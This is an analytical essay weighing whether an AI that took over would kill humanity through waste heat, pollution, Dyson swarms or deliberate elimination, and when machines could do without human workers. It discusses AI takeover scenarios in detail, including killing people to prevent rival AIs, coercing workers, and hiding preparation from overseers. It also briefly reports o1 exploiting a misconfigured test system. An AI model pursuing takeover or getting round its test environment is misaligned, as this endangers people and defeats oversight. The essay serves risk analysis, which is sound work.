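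| Warming without feedbacks | Possible consequence | Waste heat (TW) | Years at 3%, all energy use | Years at 15%, all energy use | Years at 15%, data centres only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | About 2 °C once feedbacks act | 1,200 | 136 | 27 | 67 |
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 10,300 | 208 | 42 | 81 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 21,300 | 232 | 46 | 86 |
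| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water to space | 86,900 | 279 | 56 | 95 |

The 6 °C threshold is lower than the limit for human bodies because it comes from models of food webs, in which the loss of one species leads to the loss of others. At 42 °C of warming, the average surface temperature would be 57 °C. Many machines could still run at that temperature, though they would need more cooling and sturdier parts.

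The equation treats the planet as a single point with a fixed atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam tested it on a projected 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat over the continental United States and western Europe, and got 0.36 °C of warming, where detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Feedbacks would make the larger amounts of warming arrive roughly 30 years sooner at 3 percent growth and 6 years sooner at 15 percent. If machines somehow released only a tenth as much heat for the same work, the same warming would arrive 77 years later at 3 percent growth and 15 years later at 15 percent.

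Waste heat would build up much too slowly to kill everyone by Critch's dates. For data centres alone to release 1,200 TW by 2050, their energy use would have to rise by about 49 percent every year from 2025, more than three times the growth rate the IEA expects up to 2030. A machine economy that built its own factories might grow that fast, but the resulting warming would be 2 °C, which is dangerous but far from enough to kill everyone.

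### Why solar power adds less heat than nuclear power

The dates above assume that every unit of energy adds a unit of heat. This is true of fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, which later becomes heat as well, so each unit of electricity adds about three units of heat to the Earth. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would add a similar amount.

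A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only because it is darker than what it covers:

extra heat per unit of electricity = (share of light the ground reflected − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency

If a field reflects 20 percent of sunlight, and a solar panel placed on it reflects 10 percent and converts 20 percent into electricity, each unit of electricity adds half a unit of heat. The same panel on desert sand that reflects 35 percent adds 1.25 units. Balbi and Lingam calculate a minimum of 0.3 units for an ideal panel, which would convert all the sunlight it receives into electricity. Wind and hydroelectric power add no direct heat, because they use energy already moving through the air and water.

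A solar-powered machine economy would run out of land before it overheated the planet. At 8 watts per square metre, panels over all the land on Earth would produce about 1,200 TW of electricity and add 600 to 1,500 TW of heat. That would warm the surface by 0.4 to 0.9 °C without feedbacks, or by about 1 to 2.3 °C with them. The panels would also cover all farmland, which would harm people more than the warming.

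With nuclear power, heat would become a problem before land use. Producing 1,200 TW of electricity from fission would release about 3,600 TW of heat, enough to warm the Earth by roughly 5 °C with feedbacks, while the plants would take up a small fraction of the land. Machines that ran on fission or fusion might therefore leave farmland alone for longer but still make the Earth too hot for people.

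Burning coal and gas would cause problems soonest. According to Balbi and Lingam, greenhouse gases from human activity already trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times the direct heat from all human energy use. An AI that burned fossil fuel to expand quickly could warm the planet by several degrees long before its waste heat mattered, although it would eventually run out of fuel.

Moving the computers into orbit would avoid the problem, because they would radiate their heat straight to space. Moving only the solar panels would still warm the Earth, because all the power beamed down would be energy that the Earth would not otherwise have received. Slower growth would also keep the Earth cooler, but it would somewhat disadvantage the machines.

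### Whether people could run out of oxygen

Oxygen appears on Critch's list of resources that people need and machines could use up, but the atmosphere holds an enormous amount of it, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes. The most destructive fire imaginable would burn every living thing on Earth. The 2018 census of life by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo puts the carbon in living matter at about 550 billion tonnes. Each 12 tonnes of carbon combine with 32 tonnes of oxygen, so the fire would consume

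550 billion × 32/12 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² tonnes of oxygen

That is about 0.1 percent of the oxygen supply. If all the dead plant matter in the world's soils burned too, the total would still be well under 1 percent. With no plants left to replace it, the remaining oxygen would slowly react with rocks and volcanic gases, but it would take millions of years to disappear. People would starve within months or years, while there was still plenty of oxygen to breathe.

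Burning fossil fuels, too, would make the Earth dangerously hot before it left people short of oxygen. To lower oxygen from 21 to 20 percent of the air, people would have to burn about 21,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 2,000 years of fossil fuel use at today's rate. Each molecule of oxygen used would become one of carbon dioxide. If all of that stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would rise to more than 20 times its present level and warm the Earth by roughly 14 °C. Anyone who could survive the heat would still have enough oxygen to breathe.

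An AI could remove oxygen from the air on purpose, perhaps to protect its machines from rust and fire. Industrial plants use about 200 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne of oxygen from air. At that rate, separating half the atmosphere's oxygen would take about 670 years of humanity's current energy use. A machine economy with 1,200 TW of power could do it in about 11 years. People at sea level would then get as little oxygen as climbers do at 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent town.

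Removing oxygen from the air to prevent corrosion would be an odd choice, because painting steel or filling a building with nitrogen would protect the machines with far less effort. A factory that refined iron ore with electricity would also release oxygen into the air, since the ore is a compound of iron and oxygen.

### Which change would reach people first

Toxins would be the first problem, because a small quantity can contaminate a large supply of water. The European Union allows at most one microgram of mercury in a litre of drinking water, so one tonne is enough to bring a cubic kilometre of pure water to the limit. Data centres and their suppliers use up only about half a cubic kilometre a year. A careless mining industry could deprive people of more water by contaminating it than by using it.

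Toxins can also spread around the world within a human lifetime. Lead from petrol reached Greenland's ice within a few decades of first being added to the fuel. Killing everyone with toxins would be much harder, since people can filter water and move away from the worst places, but they need power for the filtering and uncontaminated land to move to.

Water shortages would follow in dry regions, and they have already led to disputes near some data centres. If data centres kept using water as they do now and grew by 15 percent a year, then in about 57 years they would use as much water as farms withdraw. Machines could easily avoid this by using seawater or sealed cooling systems, and they would have a reason to do so wherever fresh water became scarce enough to interrupt their own work.

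Waste heat would take longer to become dangerous. If data centres ran on nuclear power and their electricity use grew by 15 percent a year, the power plants would release 1,200 TW of heat after about 60 years, enough for about 2 °C of warming. Burning fossil fuels could cause dangerous warming much sooner. Oxygen loss would be the last of these changes to matter, and it probably never would unless an AI set out to remove oxygen.

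Heat would be the hardest of these changes to escape. A filter can clean a family's drinking water even when the river is poisoned. Air conditioning can cool a house, but it would not save crops in the fields, and the heat it removed would still have to leave the planet.

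## What machines would gain from using up living things, and what sparing humans would cost

Heat, pollution and lost farmland would harm people as side effects of an AI's growth. An AI could also use living things themselves for the energy and chemical elements they contain. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, makes that argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and every other creature that can feel.

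Many people expect such an AI to leave the Earth alone, because the Sun and the asteroids offer far more energy and material. Soares replies that the AI wouldn't have to choose, since it could use the Sun and the biosphere as well. Burning a forest is worthwhile whenever

energy released by burning > energy spent on harvesting and burning

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the Sun. A forest meets it easily, but plankton in the open ocean probably don't, because the living matter in a cubic metre of seawater contains at most a few kilojoules of energy, and pumping the water through a filter could use more than that.

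### How much energy living things contain

Soares gives one figure, which he says he is recalling from memory. Burning a square metre of biosphere, he writes, yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The 550 billion tonnes of carbon in the world's living things hold about 37 billion joules per tonne, so the total is

550 billion × 37 billion joules ≈ 2 × 10²² joules

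The Earth absorbs that much sunlight in about two days. On land, where most living matter is, the average square metre holds five or six days' worth, and a square metre of dense rainforest holds about a month's. Soares's figure is therefore too high for the average square metre and too low for a rainforest.

Machines would gain almost nothing from using up human bodies. All the people on Earth weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly a sixth of which is carbon. Their bodies hold about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 20 seconds.

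An AI could burn living things only once. If power stations turned a third of the heat into electricity, burning the whole biosphere would supply as much electricity as solar panels on all the Earth's land would produce in about two months. The gain would be negligible for a machine economy with a Dyson swarm, because burning the biosphere would release about 2 × 10²² joules of heat, and the Sun gives off that much energy in about 50 millionths of a second.

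Living matter would be worth more to an AI that was just starting out. The same electricity could run today's data centres for nearly 4,000 years, or for a little over 40 years if their consumption grew by 15 percent a year. But the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas contain roughly twice as much energy as all living things and are much easier to collect. An AI that needed energy quickly would probably burn those first.

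Soares also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." But people are a small source of material. The air holds more than 10,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies, which together contain about 33,000 tonnes of iron, an amount the world's steelworks produce in about ten minutes. An AI might still collect these atoms if they were worth the effort, but people would be in far more danger from what it did to their surroundings.

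### What a delay would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase the resources an AI could eventually obtain by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible. He thought the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth liveable might slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

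Even a short delay has a price for an AI that wants to spread as far as it can. The universe is expanding, and every year some distant galaxies pass beyond the reach of any probe, however fast. A probe that left today at the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year each year, and volume depends on the cube of distance, so

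share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

A month's delay costs about one part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

Ryan Greenblatt made similar estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also ranks three things the AI could preserve by how much it would give up to preserve each one. In the table, the delays for the Earth and for uploads and the share for shelters come from the formula above. The other figures are Greenblatt's.

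| What the AI preserves | Share of reachable resources it gives up | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Probably under one billionth | Under 5.5 years |
| People in shelters | Under one 66-billionth | Probably under a month |
| People as uploads | About one trillionth, perhaps less | About two days |

An upload is a digital copy of a person's brain that runs on a computer. Nobody can make one today. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would be content with it after reflection. Uploading would take an AI fewer resources than any other way of keeping people, but under that definition it could also count as killing them.

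These estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humans apply only if the AI is patient and has no rivals. They are also guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and neither he nor Christiano calculates how long it would take to protect people.

### Keeping people alive without the biosphere

An AI that wanted people to survive would not have to save anything else. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters. Boiling the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. A machine economy with 1,200 TW of power would need almost 100,000 years to produce that much energy, but one with a Dyson swarm could collect it from about ten seconds of the Sun's output.

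Food in a shelter could come from the bacterial protein that Leger and colleagues analysed, at about 1,400 watts of electricity per person. Making oxygen by splitting water would add roughly 200 watts. For 8.2 billion people the total is

8.2 billion × 1,600 watts ≈ 13,000 GW

The Earth receives 170 million GW of sunlight, about 13,000 times the power needed to feed people in shelters a basic diet. The shelters would also need heating and repairs, and the people in them would need more varied food. Even if this raised the power needed tenfold, an AI that let the biosphere die but kept people alive in shelters could use more than 99.9 percent of the sunlight it would otherwise have to leave for the Earth.

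Moving everyone indoors would be the hard part. To do it in a month, the AI would have to shelter about 270 million people a day, roughly 20 times the number who now travel by air daily. It could expand at full speed until it had enough factories for this, pause while people moved in, and then continue. It could also build the shelters around existing cities. A delay of a month is plausible for an industry much larger than today's, but only if the air and water were still fit for people when the shelters were ready.

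An AI with a slight wish to preserve humans might do so in whatever way satisfied that wish with the fewest resources. Humans do something similar when they keep honeybees and let wild bees disappear. The ban on CFCs protected wild animals because they share an atmosphere with people, but an AI that housed people in sealed buildings would not need to preserve that atmosphere for them.

### Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm

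Capturing the Sun's whole output would leave no sunlight for the Earth. Soares argues that such a project would kill everyone even if the AI never touched the biosphere. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, describes how it might be done. Machines would mine Mercury, put mirrors into orbit around the Sun and use the power from each batch to launch the next. By their calculation, this would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four. The Earth would get almost normal sunlight for 27 years and lose most of it in the final two or three.

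To spare the Earth, the AI would have to let through the light that now reaches it. The Earth is a disc of radius R (6,400 km) at a distance d (150 million km) from the Sun, so its share of the light is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. But the gap would have to follow the Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun in 88 days, so one in the plane of the Earth's orbit would pass between the Earth and the Sun about every 116 days.

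The AI could give the collectors small engines and move them aside whenever they were about to cast a shadow on the Earth. The gap would then cover about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm at any moment. Alternatively, the AI could keep a ring empty all the way around the swarm, as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun. The ring would cover R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 100,000 times as much as the gap.

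The ring would also be hard to keep empty, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice, so orbiting collectors would keep passing through it. It would stay empty only if the pressure of sunlight held the collectors in place, and they would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre for that to work. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors weigh almost 4 kilograms per square metre. Collectors that move aside seem more practical, though they would need fuel and maintenance for as long as the AI wants the Earth to have daylight.

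Both shares are also too small, because they were calculated as if the Sun were a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and people would see only a small part of it through a gap that small. For full daylight, the gap at Mercury's distance must be about 860,000 km across. That is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere if collectors move aside, and 0.7 percent if a ring stays empty. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed the Earth, so the energy lost could still be close to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total.

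*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises another difficulty. The collectors would give off infrared radiation, which could overheat the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. If machines used all the power inside the swarm, as much energy would flow outward as before, but as heat instead of light. If the Earth received this heat on top of its usual sunlight, it would take in about twice as much energy. By Balbi and Lingam's equation, that would warm the planet by about 54 °C, more than enough for it to start losing its water.

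Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once an AI encloses the Sun, but the Earth might stay warm in total darkness if the swarm's heat still reached it. Plants would die in either case, and so would nearly all animals.

Sparing the Earth would take design work and upkeep as well as sunlight. These demands are small for an AI that can build a swarm, and smaller still for one that goes on to other stars. Such an AI could reach roughly 10²¹ stars, so it would lose far less by giving people the entire Sun than from a month's delay.

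### Why an indifferent AI would refuse a small price

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humans, but denies that this would save anyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to about $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it; he would have to want something that the payment achieved.

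An AI that can choose freely will spare humans only if

v > c

Here v is the value the AI places on human survival and c is what it would give up by sparing people, both as shares of everything it could achieve. Christiano and Greenblatt argue that c is very small. But for an AI indifferent to human survival, v is zero, so it would not give up even one part in a trillion to spare people.

Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning in the other direction. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 GW. An AI that wanted people to live could find that much power on Earth, so it wouldn't need the rest of the solar system. If the AI didn't care about people, the solar system's size wouldn't lead it to spare them.

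A tiny share of an AI's resources can also be an enormous amount. If the AI could reach 20 billion galaxies, one billionth of its resources would be 20 galaxies, and a month's delay would put about a third of a galaxy out of reach. An AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still choose billions of extra stars over human survival. Greenblatt's argument holds only if the AI would set aside a small share for people regardless of what else it could do with that share. Humans often divide their resources this way, but an AI that compared each use of its resources with the best alternative would not.

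Some people hope that humans could support themselves through trade. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns saves the more efficient country one hour of work in 26 and the less efficient country five hours in 50.

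The principle of comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain more from trading than from not trading, but not that the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking the weaker side's land. The sunlight that falls on the Earth comes to about 20 million watts per person. If panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, it could run 4,000 one-kilowatt machines per person. For trade to be worth more to the AI than taking the sunlight, each person would have to produce more of what it wanted than those 4,000 machines could. Yudkowsky compares people in this position to horses, whose owners sent many of them to slaughter once cars could do their work for less than the price of hay.

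His argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the Sun's light. He expects companies to keep building more ambitious systems, because an AI that settled for one solar panel in the woods would earn them nothing. He also points to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the program it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system, started a new copy of the program and got the answer that way. That shows persistence at an assigned task, which is quite different from wanting unlimited energy. His point about competition between companies is stronger, because a single AI with open-ended goals could use up the light.

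### Races, impatience and mistakes

Even an AI that cared a little about people might not protect them, because doing so could mean giving up much more than a billionth of what it could otherwise obtain. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Delaying a few days to protect people can greatly reduce what one AI obtains if the others don't wait, even though such a delay hardly affects how much a whole civilization of AIs can obtain.

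Suppose two AIs of equal size double their industry every T months, and one of them pauses for d months to protect people. Its share of their combined industry falls to

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(d/T))

If industry doubles every month, a side that pauses for one month sees its share fall from a half to a third. If industry doubles once a year, the share falls to 48.6 percent. That loss of 1.4 percentage points is still about a billion times what an AI without rivals would lose from the same delay. In a war, the slower side could lose everything because of even a small disadvantage.

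The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to wait, since then none would fall behind. Greenblatt therefore treats a race as dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate. To agree on a pause, they would need some way to check that everyone was waiting, and at least one party would have to care enough about people to propose it.

Greenblatt also writes that small amounts of caring may not be enough if the AI is so impatient that it would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. Even slight impatience would cause a loss that large. An AI that valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08 percent from a month's delay, more than 800 times his threshold. Economists often assume that people discount the future by more than 1 percent a year.

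He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they have less to gain from a long struggle and more reason to accept a deal. Their willingness to accept a deal helps only if someone offers them one worth taking. If takeover were quick, an impatient AI would lose little by attempting it.

An AI could also fail to act on a motive it had. People and organisations seldom carry out very small wishes that have nothing to do with their main work, because every task takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks an AI might be better at this during a huge industrial expansion, but he doesn't rule out that it would never get round to saving anyone.

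### Conflict with humans

Soares also gives a reason unrelated to energy for a superintelligence to kill people. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone, since people would try to evade surveillance.

Christiano agrees that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win, but he estimates that a very powerful one could reduce the danger from humans to almost nothing using less than a trillionth of its resources. Other readers of Soares's essay suggested that an AI could confiscate all advanced computer chips or assign several AI guards to each person. At 10 kilowatts per person, the guards would need 82,000 GW, which is over four times the world's present energy use but only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

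The danger would therefore be greatest early on, when the AI was strong enough to kill most people but not to ignore them. Greenblatt estimates that, if industrial expansion did not cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. He notes that an AI might instead keep people alive because it temporarily needed human allies.

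John-Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt underestimates the role of human resistance. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), he argues that people would resist if machines started boiling the oceans. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or force it to treat them as an enemy. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost at once. It would also have to care just enough to avoid killing everyone, but not enough to prevent billions of deaths.

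Levin therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He gives a 63 percent chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a small remnant under complete control, and an 8 percent chance of something in between. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of about 50 percent.

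Levin supports this pattern by pointing out that societies withstand damage until their defences fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep most patients alive until beds run out. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers without killing all of them.

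Levin's argument is convincing for an AI that people could still hurt. It is weaker for one that had already won, because resistance would then give it little reason to kill. The comparison with airliners also overlooks that an AI, unlike a crashing plane, could choose to stop killing people once they were no longer a threat, if it had any reason to. Greenblatt's middle outcomes require the AI to have such a reason, so the dispute depends on how much the AI cares about people.

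### Whether the AI would care at all

Greenblatt and Soares agree that everyone would die if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt writes that the deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion. The two disagree about whether a powerful AI would be that indifferent.

Greenblatt thinks it is about 85 percent likely that AIs which took over would have at least a small motive to preserve humans, and about 20 percent likely that such a motive would not be enough. Together these give

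0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

or a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and works. After allowing for AIs that care a great deal and AIs that don't expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity at 25 percent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent. Deaths in the takeover and AIs that actively want to kill people raise his estimate for extinction to about 25 percent.

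The result depends heavily on the 85 percent. A reader of his notes gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even slightly. Replacing 85 percent with 15 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from 70 percent to 12. Both estimates rest only on judgement, and no experiment has measured this number.

Christiano argues that an AI might care slightly about humans because minds tend to have many untidy preferences, it would have dealt with humans throughout its early existence, and there are many ways to care a little about the civilization that made you. He adds that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and people spend far more on things they hardly care about. A billionth of their income is roughly $100,000 a year, and they spend well over that on monkeys. Yet more than half of all primate species are in danger of extinction, because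 sparing monkeys means leaving forests standing, which costs people much more than a billionth of their income. Humans could survive on far less caring than monkeys need if sparing humans really takes as small a share of an AI's resources as Christiano thinks.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI might care about humans because language models learn from human writing and developers try to give them human values. Even if this only partly works, an AI might be about as considerate towards humans as humans would be towards a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which most people would not want to wipe out. Soares argues that today's models could sound caring without caring about anyone, because they can predict how a caring person would sound. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as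 making it fully share human values.

Yudkowsky's comparison gives a reason to expect that an AI would not come to care about humans by chance. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more possible things to buy than that. But an AI trained on human writing would not choose what to care about at random. Humans would be one of the subjects it knew most about, which makes it more likely to have some attitude towards them, though not necessarily a kind one.

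An AI might also keep people alive because someone else wants them alive. Greenblatt gives some weight to the possibility that it could meet aliens who would pay it for having kept humans alive. Some writers add that the AI might suspect it was in a test run by others who would reward it for sparing people. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that someone powerful somewhere would care about human survival, but is less certain that the AI would respond to such offers. Soares doesn't rule out a sale to aliens, but he expects the AI to kill people first and sell records of their brains.

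An AI that cared a little might also care about the wrong thing. Soares notes that humans who decided to preserve nature might still redesign it, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI with a weak interest in people might likewise replace them with a modified version that suited it better, and doing so would probably take fewer resources than looking after the originals.

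## Whether machines would need humans or the biosphere after all

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because it needed them. Computers today would stop without miners, chip makers, power-station staff and repair crews. Those workers have to eat, so the machines depend indirectly on soil, rain and harvests. James Lovelock thought machines would also need living things more directly, to keep the Earth cool.

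### What would happen to an AI that killed everyone today

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that such an AI would doom itself. People run the power stations and make the spare parts, so the grid would fail without them. GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps scattered across the world and only a few companies at each. Much of the skill exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

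AI Impacts argues that although an AI might be clever enough to do all this work itself, it couldn't be sure until it had tried, and if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on untested skills. It could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI running its own grid or chip factory far more easily than they would notice a hidden goal. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to carry on, but it would need nearly all of them to cooperate, in many countries.

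The last objection is that the AI might not mind dying. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, but concedes that some humans kill others and then themselves.

The reply about practice is the weakest of these because it depends on people treating an AI running a chip factory as a warning, and many companies would treat it as a success. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can. An AI could then practise openly while doing work that customers pay for.

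A reader of the essay objected that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks partial remedies, such as rationing chips. If a GPU lasts six years in constant use and does not age in storage, an AI that ran a tenth of its chips at a time could keep running for 60 years. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years and need little attention. The AI would still have to build a chip factory with whatever robots it had, and one serious mistake could be fatal.

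Waiting would be much safer, and a patient AI would lose very little by it. Galaxies pass out of reach so slowly that it would lose only about two billionths of its potential resources by waiting ten years. The argument therefore gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone yet, but no reason to remain dependent on humans.

### How many people this protects

Nobody has counted the people whose work keeps AI running. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions. She gave that figure in a 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, published as Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

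Suppose an AI needs 50 million human workers, and each worker needs three other people to grow food, provide care and raise the next generation. That makes 200 million people, or 2.4 percent of humanity. At today's average cropland per person, they would need about 380,000 square kilometres, also 2.4 percent of the total. The AI could let everyone else starve and use the rest of the world's farmland for solar panels.

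The workers would at least be spread across many places. Lee points out that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be in Chile to do the jobs the robots can't. Other people climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. The air would have to stay breathable and the heat bearable in all these places, and anyone else living there would benefit too.

Humans could also be needed without being free. In a January 2026 essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra writes that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. He hopes people would refuse, but thinks such a society could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace them.

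Refusing to work is effective only while machines need many people. Fifty million workers in dozens of countries would be hard to coerce, and a strike by even some of them could stop chip production. Cotra notes that once a few thousand or a few hundred people are enough, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could sustain an AI takeover. People would therefore lose most of their bargaining power well before machines could do without human workers entirely.

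### When machines could manage alone

Cotra's test for self-sufficiency is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build facilities to house the chips. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. She thinks machines might pass this test within five years, and that they will more likely than not pass it by early 2036.

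Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never does.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Factories now produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Cotra accepts that they are not very useful yet, but she thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls them. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. He also distrusts forecasts of rapid adoption because of Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years ago the robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but they are still uncommon, even though the company has grown.

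Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra about hardware. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work when something competent controls it. Some amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. These examples are good evidence about dexterity but weaker evidence about Lee's other concern, because people maintained the remote-controlled arms.

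Cotra's date requires robots to be durable as well as intelligent, and a rough calculation shows how much durability matters. Suppose factories make 10,000 capable robots this year and double their output every year. If the robots never wear out, there will be 50 million in the thirteenth year. If each lasts only a week, factories must make 2.6 billion a year to keep 50 million working, and they won't reach that rate until about the nineteenth year. At Unitree's price, those robots would cost $35 trillion a year, about a third of what the world economy produces.

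Skills that nobody has written down are another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on those skills because it would be profitable, and expects later systems to learn faster by trial and error. She also mentions that a very advanced AI could do without robots by designing microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Neither can say when that would happen.

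### How fast a machine economy could grow

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen once AI could do all human mental work, without predicting when that will be. He takes the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, replaces workers with robots and chips, and calculates how fast the industries could grow if they reinvested everything. He finds that their output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

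The start would be slower because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Factories might hire more people during the boom, so machines could depend most on human labour just before they stopped needing it.

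Growth might also speed up as it went on. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion* (2025), think the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate itself doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on, the total time would approach

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

Physical limits would end this series early. A reader objected that factories running on solar power can't double as quickly as Davidson and Hadshar assume. Panels have to generate the energy needed to make more panels, which takes roughly a year at present. Even if all their power went into new panels, their number could not double in less than

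0.69 × 1 year ≈ 8 months

Better panels would lower that limit, and nuclear power would have a different one. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not. A brilliant AI without robots would therefore depend on people for longer than one might expect.

Some tasks might resist automation. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good answer to the claim that such tasks would prevent rapid growth, but it doesn't show that machines could survive without people. Even after growing 20-fold, an economy could stop if nobody were left to do essential work such as repairs.

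### When people would stop being useful

Self-sufficient machines could still find people useful. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra describes three stages that an industry could pass through:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, though far less than with them.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left, because working with them and feeding them takes more effort than their help is worth.

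No major industry has reached even the first stage. If all farm workers stopped today, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero.

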